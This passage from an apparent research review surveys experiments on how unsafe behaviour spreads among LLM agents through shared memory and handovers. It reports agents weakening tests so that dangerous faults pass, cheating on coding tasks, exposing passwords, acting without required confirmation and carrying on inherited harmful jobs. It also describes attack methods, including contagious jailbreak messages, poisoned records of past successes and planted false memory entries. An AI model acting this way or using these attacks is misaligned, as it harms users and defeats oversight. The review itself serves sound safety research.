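The late adoptions are hard to fit into a model of spread. The equation assumes that an agent either has the error or doesn't, but these agents had read the content and ignored it, then acted on it many turns later without any new exposure.

The task also affects how easily an agent adopts such content. Given the same kinds of injection, GPT-4o mini adopted it in 28% of runs when recommending code, 37% when looking up information, and 99% when analysing a program's security. Wang suggests that security tasks involve following detailed instructions closely, which makes the model more likely to follow planted ones too.

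### Fading when agents keep separate memories

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, found that an implanted message can die out when each agent keeps its own memory. Their agents, which ran on Llama 3 8B, talked in pairs. One agent asked a question, such as which restaurant in town is best, the other searched its memory for an answer, and the first saved the reply. A single attacker tried to get the whole group to accept a wrong answer, using a message worded to make the search more likely to find it.

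The search stopped favouring the message within about three hand-overs, because each agent answered in its own words and the special wording disappeared. After the first hand-over, the search still ranked the message above correct information. After the second, it ranked the message above only irrelevant information, and from the third on, above neither. The false content faded more slowly, and even after six retellings it could mislead a model that received it. The error mostly stopped spreading because later agents no longer came across it.

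The effect depended on which agents could talk to each other. In runs of up to 150 rounds with 20 agents, the attacker misled agents in an average of 69% of answers when everyone could talk to everyone, but in only about 20% when the agents were connected in a line or a star. The attack added little in lines and stars, where 13% to 14% of answers were wrong in the same way even in comparison runs without the special wording. The error stopped spreading there after about 40 rounds.

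The attacker's effect also weakened in bigger groups where everyone could talk to everyone. The share of misled answers fell from 97% in groups of six to 69% in groups of 20 and 32% in groups of 100. This may be partly because one attacker needs longer to reach 100 agents through one-to-one conversations, and the experiment had a fixed length.

A shared transcript removes this protection because the last agent reads the same words as the first. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that hostility lasted longer with full transcripts. Separate memories are not a reliable defence against a deliberate attacker, though, since Men and colleagues also showed that a message designed to survive retelling spreads much further.

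### How group size changes the outcome

The growth condition suggests that bigger groups are more vulnerable. If every agent reads every other agent, the spectral radius is one less than the number of agents. With $\beta=0.02$ and $\delta=0.1$, an error would die out in a group of three but grow in a group of seven. The fitted values cast some doubt on this, since $\beta$ appears to fall as agents read more messages. Men and colleagues also found that bigger groups were less vulnerable when agents had separate memories. So the effect of size probably depends on whether the added agents read a shared record or only talk to other agents.

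*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines group size more thoroughly, using a simple game. In each encounter, two agents from a larger group each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, but the group has no shared record. The group nearly always settles on one word, although nobody asks it to.

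Running thousands of language-model agents would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated them instead. An agent with a memory of five encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, they measured once how likely each model was to choose each word, then used the stored probabilities to simulate groups of any size. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models. The researchers tested Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on eleven pairs of words.

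A group could settle on a different word from the one its members preferred at the start. Some groups strengthened an existing preference, some developed one that the individual agents lacked, and some settled on the word that the individual agents liked less. Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, but the term refers only to a group departing from its members' preferences, not directly to harmful conduct or human values.

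Outcomes are more predictable in larger groups. In groups of three, GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of the runs that reached agreement. The share was 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000. A few early choices can decide the outcome in a small group because they quickly fill each agent's memory, whereas in a large group early accidents cancel out and the result depends on how the agents generally tend to respond to their memories. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

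If continuing a harmful task and refusing it compete as the two words in the game do, a small group's behaviour would depend a lot on who objects first, while a large group would almost always reach the same outcome. This is a guess, because choosing between two words carries no risk and gives a model nothing to refuse. The game also shows that one agent's behaviour may not predict a large group's. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed that preference. The AutoGen groups in PsySafe had two agents and those of Xie and colleagues had three to five, too few to show a reversal that begins at six.

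## Does the danger grow as the stored record gets longer?

In the most direct test, an agent gave unsafe answers more often as its memory filled up with ordinary work, but the rate barely rose with a memory design that favours recent messages. In other experiments, a single stored entry caused most of the harm and further entries added little. The question matters most for the searchable store, because it lasts from one task to the next and can gather entries from hundreds of unrelated jobs.

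Most of this evidence comes from single agents that use their own memory. Only one of the experiments, on records of past successes, tests a group of agents with a memory store.

### Replaying a history and freezing the memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues use a checkpoint method, asking an agent the same questions with frozen copies of its memory and with no memory. To make each copy, they empty the memory and replay the first $\ell$ messages of a history, so that the agent stores whatever its memory design would store. They then ask 40 questions, increase $\ell$ by 200 and repeat the process.

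The result for memory design $a$ at length $\ell$ is

$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} U_a(x,\ell),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of questions and $U_a(x,\ell)$ is 1 if memory caused a violation on question $x$ and 0 otherwise. Violations include leaking private information and making promises that the agent has no authority to make.

The agents were office assistants with three kinds of history: real Enron mailboxes and two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. None of the messages came from an attacker. In a typical failure, a diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant's reply includes details from another diabetic patient's file because the search returned that file as relevant.

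The researchers tested the agents on a random set of questions and on a harder set built from questions that had caused a violation in a pilot run. Violation rates on the harder set are therefore higher than an office would see. If the pilot used a long memory, choosing questions that caused violations in it would also bias the harder set towards showing a rise with memory length. The random set, which was not chosen this way, showed the same rise at lower rates.

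### How the eight memory designs differed

The rate usually rose as the stored record got longer, and it rose most in memory designs that search the whole history by meaning. The table describes five of the eight designs. The other three were Full Memory, MemoryBank and MemGPT.

| Design | What it tends to fetch | Violation rate as history grows |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Term Memory | Recent messages, word for word | Stays flat, often at 10–20% |
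| Long-Term Memory | Similar messages from any time | Rises |
| MemTree | Similar messages from any time, stored in a tree | Rises |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Entries from any time, often summarised | Rises |
| Generative Agents | Often summaries and general conclusions | Rises, especially in the medical practice |

The four rising designs reached about 30–50% on the invented histories, or 12 to 20 of the 40 questions. On the Enron mailboxes the rates were only about 5–15%, but they followed the same trend and the designs ranked in the same order.

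Al-Tawaha and colleagues link the differences to how far back a search reaches and to the use of summaries. A search that reaches far back is more likely to return something from the wrong context, and summaries can combine facts into a claim that no message contained. In one case, the assistant processed two authorised emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, and stored the amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. This summary added a commitment that nobody had made, whereas those in the forum experiment passed on hostility without the insults.

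A human checked a sample of the judge's labels and agreed with 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory. The true rates may therefore be about half the reported ones, and lower still for the registrar, where the judge was right less than a third of the time. Part of the rise could also be false alarms that become more common as the store grows. On the same questions, the judge gave 112 false alarms for answers written with memory and 35 for answers written without it. Some occurred when the assistant gave a person their own earlier records, which it can do only once the store contains them. The researchers argue that the judge's errors raise the rate equally at every length and so can't create a trend, but that seems too confident. The Enron results are less affected by false alarms, since the judge gave only three there.

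### Content against sequence

An agent with a long history might go wrong because of the order in which events built up, as well as the number of entries. To test this, the researchers kept the same messages in each stretch of history but changed their order. In one version they shuffled blocks of 50 messages and kept the order within each block. In the other they shuffled every message individually.

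Moving blocks of the record largely preserved the rise in danger with length. After the full shuffle, several designs still became more dangerous as the record grew, and Short-Term Memory's rate stayed low. MemTree's rate dropped substantially, probably because message order determines how it builds its tree. The rise therefore comes mainly from what the store contains, and order plays a smaller part that depends on the design.

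The order of entries matters in a transcript, where an objection in round one can change everything that follows, but a search by meaning doesn't take order into account. A store therefore has no natural point of recovery, because a harmful entry from the first week is as easy to fetch as one from yesterday.

The shuffles don't separate the effect of the number of entries from the effect of their subject matter. A longer stretch of the medical history also contains more patients with similar conditions, so the danger might not rise in a store that grew only with messages about one patient.

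If content is the main cause, groups could be at greater risk than single agents, because five agents writing to one store fill it five times as fast, with entries from five kinds of work. But a second agent might notice that a reply contains the wrong patient's details. The office experiments used one agent, so they didn't test either possibility.

### When only the harmless part grows

Memory can cause a violation only if the agent receives something that could lead to one and then uses it. If $F$ is the first event and $U$ is the violation, then

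$$\Pr(U) = \Pr(F) \times \Pr(U \mid F).$$

In the office experiments, a longer history gives the search more chances to fetch the wrong entry, which raises $\Pr(F)$. A second experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues holds $\Pr(F)$ fixed and tests whether harmless memory changes what the agent does with a risky entry.

The researchers used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which an agent works on the user's computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. In each test, the memory contained a note the agent had written about a routine job, such as a health check. Following the note would expose passwords. The researchers then added either nothing or 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens (up to roughly 15,000 words) of ordinary, unrelated developer work.

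The rate of exposed passwords rose as the stored record got longer in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two of 20 tests) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the problem. The researchers measured exposure by searching the output for planted strings, without relying on a judge. These results are therefore stronger evidence for a rise than the office results, although 20 tests is a small sample.

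The researchers offer two explanations. Safety instructions may lose influence as other text piles up around them, and routine talk of configurations and services may make handling passwords look normal. The added text both lengthened the record and consisted of this routine talk, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Adding the same amount of text about recipes would show whether length alone is enough.

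The first explanation, if right, fits the persona experiments, in which models drifted out of their assigned characters over a long conversation and refused more unsafe requests. The influence of whatever the agent received at the start may fade with length, so danger would fall if that was a cruel character and rise if it was an instruction to be careful.

### Three rounds of stored answers and feedback

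A store also changes when the agent's own answers go into it. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026; not the Xie of the false-notice experiment) tested nine models, each as a single agent, over three rounds of one task each. The store began with both correct and misleading entries, such as a story about coffee curing headaches. After each round, the software added the agent's answer to the store, and the next round posed a related task that could lead to the same mistake.

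In half of the runs, a language model also played a biased user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, and this feedback went into the store too. The agent gave advice on subjects such as health and money in 108 cases and used tools in 83. The table gives the share of unsafe answers as an average of the nine models' individual rates.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
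| Advice, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

When agents gave advice, storing their answers made no difference by itself. The rate of risky answers rose only with biased feedback, and it rose most for GPT-5, from 49% to 78%. Agents find the praise stored next to the risky answer, so the answer presumably looks like a method that worked.

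On the tool tasks, the rate of harmful behaviour rose even without feedback, but apparently because the later tasks were harder, since it also rose without memory. With a store and no feedback, the rate went from 78.3% to 84.3% for the larger of two Qwen models and from 77.1% to 89.2% for the smaller. With no store, it went from 77.1% to 88.0% for the larger model and from 78.3% to 89.2% for the smaller on the same tasks. A different memory system, A-MEM, even made both models safer on these tasks than having no memory, perhaps because the store also contained correct procedures.

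The advice questions have the same control for three models. The next table shows how many percentage points the store added to the rate of unsafe answers in each round.

| Model | No feedback, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Biased feedback, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35 / 20 / 23 | 36 / 25 / 28 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42 / 19 / 15 | 42 / 28 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 / 23 / 34 | 39 / 40 / 59 |

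Memory clearly made advice more dangerous, but for both Qwen models its effect was largest in round one, before the agent had stored anything of its own. The effect grew over the rounds only for Gemini with biased feedback. The smaller Qwen model had little room for a further rise because its rates were above 90% in later rounds. Xie and colleagues conclude that evolving memory contributes significantly to the failures, but their controls mostly measure the effect of the misleading entries they put in at the start.

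In a group, another agent, such as the model that scores entries for some shared stores, could take the place of the biased user. MemEvoBench had only one agent, so this is an inference.

### Lessons from harmless requests

An agent can also write a harmful rule after a reasonable request. Suppose the owner of the kettle shop asks an agent to delete an old draft and adds that it needn't check first. The agent records that the owner doesn't want confirmation requests. The next month, without asking, it changes the bank account that receives the shop's payments.

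*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this pattern in six recent models. In each test, an agent completed a harmless session and wrote a note. A fresh session of the same model then received either the note or the transcript of the first session, along with a task for which the lesson from the first session was wrong.

They describe the mistake as one of scope. If a user permits direct action only in situation $c_0$, an accurate note reads "act directly in $c_0$" and a careless one reads "act directly". An agent that follows the accurate note does no harm in other situations. An agent that follows the careless note acts wrongly whenever the situation $x$ differs from $c_0$, so its harm rate is $P(x \neq c_0)$, even though the remembered action was correct when it happened.

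The notes dropped conditions from the user's instructions, and judges rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction. On everyday tasks with serious consequences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 0.4% of runs with no memory, 34% with the transcript and 79% with its own note. Notes that looked fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest, so reading the notes is a poor way to find the dangerous ones.

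In Wang and colleagues' forum experiment, the transcript had the larger effect because hostile wording spread. Here the transcript usually did less damage than the note, since the transcript also shows that the permission was for a trivial chore. The difference shrank when the agent had to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, and on those tasks the transcript sometimes did slightly more damage.

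Liang and colleagues studied the effect of more sessions by having agents repair outdated software tests. The program was correct and locked, so the right repair was to change the test. In the later task, the program instead had a dangerous fault, such as giving administrator rights to an unknown user, and the test caught it. The table shows how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

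| Model | No memory | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

One harmless session caused more than half of the damage for the two Sonnet models, but for Opus 4.7 that took several sessions. After five, only Sonnet 4.6's rate of bad repairs rose much further, and Opus 4.8's rose and then fell. Each figure comes from six notes, each tested 100 times, so a single note that always leads to the bad repair adds nearly 17 points. Two notes could explain Opus 4.8's fall from 41% to 18%.

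Fable 5, the strongest of these models, hardly changed, but greater capability does not reliably protect a model. On a separate benchmark of coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, notes from ten repair sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Sonnet 4.6's by only four points.

Each test used one agent and its own notes. This resembles a group in one respect, because a fresh session, like a colleague, has no information about the original request beyond what the memory contains. But the software presented the memory as the agent's own, and an agent may give less weight to a colleague's note. The tasks were also deliberately outside the scope of the notes, so the rates show that the behaviour can happen but don't estimate how often it happens in use.

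### Users who share one store

When several people use the same agent, a rule that is right for one of them can mislead the others. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in *No Attacker Needed* (2026). In one example, a user asks how many patients a hospital had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When another user asks the same question without defining "last year", the agent gives a count for the past 12 months, although this user meant the calendar year.

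The researchers wrote 34 such rules and paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject, keeping only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the rule in its memory. The agents either queried two hospital databases, where they fetched similar past records, or worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where they saw the full history of everyone's conversations. The rule changed the later result in 60% and 71% of runs on the two databases and in 57% of runs on Slack.

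Most users would not have noticed the failures. In one database, 98% of failures were confident wrong answers and only 2% gave no answer. In the other, which has a more complicated structure, 41% gave no answer because the altered query often broke.

Cleaning each conversation before saving it cut the rate on Slack from 57% to 6%. On the databases, it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The cleaner removed the rule from the text but left the saved code unchanged, and later queries copied that code.

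Yang and colleagues found that one earlier interaction was enough to cause these errors. A longer store still raises the risk because it is more likely to contain a misleading rule. If 1% of entries would mislead a given task, a store with 100 entries has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and a store with 1,000 almost certainly does. The search retrieves only a few entries, so the risk of error rises more slowly, but a misleading rule about the same subject as the task is likely to be among them.

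The experiment had one agent and several users. Agents that share a store face the same problem between roles, for example if a sales agent's definition of "active customer" ends up in a legal agent's report. But Yang and colleagues measured wrong results, and their agents had no reason to refuse any of the rules, so harmful instructions might spread less easily.

### A false claim inside a record of success

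Many shared stores keep records of tasks that a team solved, so that the team can reuse what worked. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, showed that one dishonest member can exploit this. In each group, three agents debated multiple-choice questions for two rounds and then voted. One agent, the insider (here, the seeded agent), helped the team answer an earlier question correctly but slipped in a false claim about a later one. Because the team succeeded, the software saved the whole conversation, including the claim.

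The table shows how often the group switched to the insider's wrong answer on questions it answered correctly when nobody interfered. All agents ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider makes the claim in the debate, no false record | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| False record in the store, insider absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
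| False record, and insider refers to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The false record was far more persuasive than the insider, especially on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Gemma's agents followed the claim in at most 8% of cases when the insider made it directly, but in about 88–93% when it also appeared in a record. Some agents worked out the right answer and then abandoned it. One correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 because the record supported that figure.

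Ahn and Chang argue that the team's success makes the claim more credible, even though the success confirms only the final answer and not every statement along the way. This is plausible, but timing could explain part of the difference. The agents read the stored records before they formed an opinion, whereas they received the insider's direct claim in the second round, after each had answered. Showing agents the claim at the start, without calling it a past success, would separate the two explanations.

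G-Memory, a store that condensed past work and returned fewer records, was safer. The full attack on GPT-5.4 nano succeeded in 22–40% of cases with this store, partly because the false record reached the group only a little over half the time. An earlier, honest-looking record was also less effective with G-Memory when no insider drew attention to it, succeeding in 10–18% of cases.

The attack became more effective as the number of false records rose from one to three, but a fourth helped on only some kinds of question. This is the only experiment here in which several agents read a common store, and that store started empty before each test and held the results of at most ten earlier tasks. The insider also knew the later question in advance. The search returns only a few records, and in a store with thousands of entries it would have many honest ones to choose from, so this attack might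 become weaker as the store grows.

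## Do agents recover once harmful work is under way?

Agents sometimes recover, but less often than falling danger rates suggest. Most agents that inherited a harmful job carried it out. Agents that reviewed their own messages rarely removed a plausible falsehood. Correcting a store of saved answers worked much better early than late.

"Recovery" can mean at least three things. An agent might refuse to join the harmful work; in the kettle team, the reviewer might decline to approve the program that posts invented reviews. An agent that had joined might stop, for example if the coder deletes the program it wrote. Or the group might correct its record by marking the plan as fraudulent in its log. Any of these can happen without the others. The coder may carry on after the reviewer refuses, and even if both stop, another team may find the uncorrected plan in the log months later.

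Refusal, stopping and correction each need different evidence. To measure refusal, a researcher has to give harmful work to an agent that has done nothing wrong so far. To measure stopping, they have to follow one agent before and after it stops doing harmful work. To measure correction, they have to check what later agents do with the record. PsySafe's falling joint danger rate mixes refusal with stopping.

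None of the three undoes damage already done. If the program has posted two hundred reviews, they stay online until somebody removes them. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of repair with 50 tasks in which an agent that operates a computer starts from a harmful situation, such as exposed personal data or a malicious process. People who compared repair plans tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted ones, though two people rating the same pair of plans agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.15). The researchers then trained a model on 1,130 such comparisons to choose among an agent's draft plans. Human judges rated the results 120 Elo points above those of the unaided agent, or about two wins in every three comparisons. The experiment assumes that a detector has already reported the harm, so it doesn't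 test whether agents notice it themselves.

### Inheriting a harmful job

The most direct test of refusal is RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios in which Wu and colleagues at Tencent gave agents a half-finished harmful job. Each scenario simulates a small workplace system, such as one that handles customer refunds, medical emails or evidence that a company must preserve for a court case. The agent has four tools. Two let it inspect the situation and learn why the planned action isn't allowed, one carries out the harmful action, and one completes the job safely.

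The researchers used a version of the open model Qwen with weakened refusals as the harmful predecessor. It read the task, made both inspections and issued the harmful command. The researchers froze the history before the command took effect and presented it to the tested agent as the work that had just taken place, with one new message, "Continue". A protected log recorded harm only if the tested agent then issued the harmful command itself. For comparison, each agent also received a legitimate task and, separately, the same harmful goal as a direct request.

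| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited job | Scenarios that turned harmful / harmless when inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 2 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 9 / 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 7 / 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 7 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, command as text | 0% | 60% | 100% | 8 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5, command as text | 0% | 21% | 53% | 5 / 0 |

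The providers for the last two rows reject a history that ends in an unanswered command, so the researchers wrote the command out as ordinary text. They keep these results separate because the format change could affect the agent. They also accessed the model labelled GPT-5.5 through a third party, which blocked three of the model's 60 runs.

The Qwen row is the least informative because the tested model was accessed through the same modified route as the model that wrote the harmful histories. Its 90% harm rate on direct requests presumably reflects its weakened refusals, and left little room for an increase. Without Qwen, harm on the inherited job in the first group ranges from 40% to 85%, which is 30 to 45 points higher than on a direct request.

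The two GLM models turned down most direct requests but carried out about half of the same goals once the work was under way. Training a model to refuse a harmful request evidently doesn't guarantee that it will abandon harmful work already under way. The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. If inheriting the job made no difference, a split as lopsided as DeepSeek's nine to none would occur about 0.4% of the time, and one as lopsided as GLM-5.3's seven to none about 1.6% of the time. For GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-5.5 the figure is 6–7%, so chance remains a possible explanation for each of those two results taken individually.

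Wu and colleagues suggest four reasons why agents carry on. An agent may assume that somebody has already authorised the earlier work, or it may take the step that fits best with what came before. The inspection results are true, which may make the plan seem credible even though it doesn't follow from them. A fully written command may also influence a model more than a sentence describing the same action. The experiment can't separate these reasons, because the inherited job differs from the direct request in all these respects at once. The researchers propose adding and removing the inspection results, the plan and the command independently.

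The tested agents chose to continue even though the history already included the rule against the action, which the inspections had revealed. This counts against the hope that agents stop once they have the facts.

### Doing nothing is different from recovering

Between 5% and 60% of inherited jobs in the first group ended without harm, but some of those agents may only have failed to act. The researchers tested this by giving agents roughly the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the text of the harmful history. The table shows the number of runs out of 20.

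| | 25% of history | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, harm | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, safe completion | 7 | 6 | 1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, safe completion | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, timed out | 9 | 11 | 2 | – |

DeepSeek caused harm only when it received the whole history, but it never completed the job safely in the 60 runs where it received only part of it. It ran out of time in 22 of those runs and left the job unresolved in the other 38. GLM-5.3 Flash used the safe tool in 14 of its 60 partial-history runs, but in only one of those 14 had it received three-quarters of the harmful history.

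GLM's partial runs were harmful in six of the 22 cases where the cut left a complete command at the end of the history, and in none of the 38 where it broke off mid-sentence. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete action carries harm from one agent to the next much better than unfinished reasoning, but their partial runs didn't quite test this. The harmful command came last in the full history, and the average share that survived each cut implies that at most one partial history can have contained it. The surviving command was therefore almost always a harmless inspection, and the agent went on to issue the harmful command itself. Perhaps a job is easier to resume when the history ends with a complete command.

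### An account borrowed from epidemics

The researchers use these results to support a wider explanation of how a group goes wrong through three processes. In *accidental mutation*, an agent working on a legitimate task takes a forbidden shortcut without having seen a bad example. The model's weights stay the same, so only that session changes. In *contagion*, another agent receives the shortcut and follows it. *Recovery* ends the episode when the affected agent recognises the problem and stops, or when somebody resets or isolates it.

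Mutations can be rare and still happen often in a large system. If each decision goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mutation in $M$ decisions is

$$P_{\text{seed}} = 1-(1-p)^M.$$

At one in 10,000, a system that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one. What follows depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that each affected agent draws in:

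$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\,q.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which an affected agent hands its work to others, $\gamma$ is the rate at which affected agents stop or are isolated, and $q$ is the probability that a recipient joins in.

In an invented case, an affected agent makes two handovers before it stops, and each recipient joins with probability 0.4. The reproduction number is 0.8, and a single mutation leads to an average of $1/(1-0.8)=5$ affected agents, including the first. If the probability of joining rises to 0.55, the reproduction number is 1.1 and the harm can keep spreading. If agents also stop twice as quickly, they make only one handover and the number falls to 0.55. Faster recovery can therefore make up for weak refusal, as long as agents stop before they have passed their work on.

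This is close to the growth condition that Xie and colleagues use for false claims, but it separates the first mistake from its spread. Making mutations rarer reduces the number of outbreaks that begin, but it does not limit an outbreak that has begun.

RogueHandoff-20 tests one handover, and the researchers observed no outbreak that passed from agent to agent. They separately checked whether agents on supposedly independent tasks could reach each other. Using mini-SWE-agent, a public tool for running coding agents, they started two isolated software environments and sent three random markers from one to the other over the default network. They supplied the address themselves and used no language model, so the test shows that a path exists but not that agents would find it. The same attempt failed with another tool, Harbor, which gave each environment its own network.

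The results also do not show that mutations are rare. A model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate of up to about 14%, by the usual 95% bound. One model wrote all the harmful histories, and they may not resemble what agents write when they go wrong on their own. Most importantly for recovery, the experiment does not estimate $\gamma$. The tested agents had caused no harm before the handover, so their behaviour is evidence about refusal rather than recovery. To learn whether an agent stops after going wrong itself, researchers would have to capture such failures and replay them to the same model, which Wu and colleagues leave for later work.

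### Correcting a group that has settled

Xie and colleagues, who planted false notices in six frameworks, argue that an error becomes harder to correct as work builds on it, which they call consensus inertia. In the kettle team, a wrong web address starts as one line in a plan. By the next round, the coder has written a program around it and the reviewer has approved tests that use it, so a correction now contradicts the plan, the program and the tests.

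The researchers measured the effect by intervening at different steps of a software project and counting the rounds of erroneous work that had accumulated before each intervention.

| Step of the correction | Agent that received it | Polluted rounds before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

These numbers don't show that late corrections fail, because they count what had built up before each correction. They would be higher for later corrections even if every correction worked immediately. Xie and colleagues conclude that late corrections are less able to reverse the error, but they don't report how many agents dropped it afterwards. The role of the agent that received the correction also changed with the timing, so the effects of role and timing can't be separated. If every step before a correction had been polluted, the counts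 would presumably have been 1, 3 and 5. The figure at step 6 was lower, which may mean that some messages no longer repeated the error by then.

A proper test would deliver the same correction to the same agent at different steps and follow the group to the end. An experiment on a store of saved answers comes closer, though it involves only one agent.

### A store that an agent fills with its own answers

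In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Chen of the self-poisoning rate), an agent answers the same question 150 times. The question asks for a figure about an invented company, such as 68.91 million, which no model could have learned in training. The memory store begins with ten entries, and in either one or nine of them the figure has one wrong digit. At each step the software picks eight entries at random, the agent answers from them, and the software adds the answer to the store without deleting anything.

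When nine of the ten first entries were false, the runs nearly always ended either mostly clean or mostly false. Of 15 runs with five small models, eight finished with at most 31% false entries. The other seven finished above 51%, six of them at 94% or more. In a larger set of 220 runs, 39 ended mostly clean, 173 mostly false, and eight in between. A plot of only the average false share would therefore suggest a moderate, steady level of error that hardly any run had.

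The outcome can be settled early, as in two runs of the model Gemma 3 27B. In both, seven of the eight entries the agent received at the first step were false. In one run it gave the true figure anyway, did so in 148 of 150 answers, and finished with 6.9% false entries in memory. In the other it repeated the false figure, did so 146 times, and finished with 99.4% false entries. An agent can therefore outnumber the errors in a badly contaminated memory by adding enough correct answers, but the same model with the same settings can also fill the memory with false ones.

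More capable models didn't avoid this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs. Knowing the answer beforehand helped somewhat. In a test on the capitals of real places, where every retrieved entry named the wrong city, models copied the error 71% of the time for the third of the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best.

Outside corrections to the store worked better when they came early. The researchers replaced 15 of the agent's 150 answers with the true figure, either at the start, spread evenly, or at the end. The store ended up mostly false in 20% of runs with early corrections, 33% with evenly spread ones and 40% with late ones, compared with 47% without any correction. With 45 corrections, the share fell to 7% when they came early but stayed at 47% when they came late.

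Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If $R$ true entries go into a store of $n$ entries with a false share of $f$, the new share is

$$f_{\text{new}} = f\cdot\frac{n}{n+R}.$$

When 90% of the existing entries are false, adding 15 true ones lowers the false share to 36% if there were 10 entries, but only to about 82% if there were 145. Early corrections also change what the agent retrieves for the rest of the run, so it has more chances to repeat the truth.

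The percentages in this comparison come from 15 runs per condition, so their exact values aren't reliable. In 220 runs without correction, about 79% ended mostly false. But the order from early to late also held in the larger sample, so the comparison is better evidence for consensus inertia than the count of polluted rounds.

Two common features of real stores make recovery less likely once most entries are false. The first is a rule that saves a new answer only if it agrees with most of the store. This rule helped or did no harm when the store started mostly clean, but when most entries were already false, it kept out corrections and pushed every model's store to about 99% false. The second is similarity search, which retrieves entries close in meaning to the question. In a small test, it returned the same eight entries at every step, because nothing in the question distinguishes the true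 figure from the false one. Only 3% of the stores that began mostly clean became mostly false, compared with 53% under random selection, but all of those that began mostly false ended that way. Real stores usually use similarity search, so the starting state may matter even more in them than in the main experiment.

This evidence applies to harmful conduct only by analogy. An agent can't tell which of two invented figures is right, but it may well recognise without outside help that a saved plan is fraudulent. A single agent writing to its own store also has no one else to object to what it saves.

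### What a falling score measures

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent's score falls as its memory store fills with errors because the agent becomes less consistent, not because it loses knowledge. They built stores with a fixed share of false entries and asked each question eight times, each time with a new random selection of entries. With 90% of entries false, four models gave the right answer on a single try between 13% and 23% of the time, but they gave it at least once in eight tries for 63% to 75% of questions. Across all stores that were at least half false, the average gap between these two rates was 38 percentage points.

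The score is $C \cdot s$, where $C$ is the share of questions the system can answer correctly at all and $s$ is how consistently it does so. If the system can answer 70% of questions correctly but does so in only 27% of attempts at them, the score is 19%. Nothing had been deleted from these memory stores, so lost information can't explain the drop.

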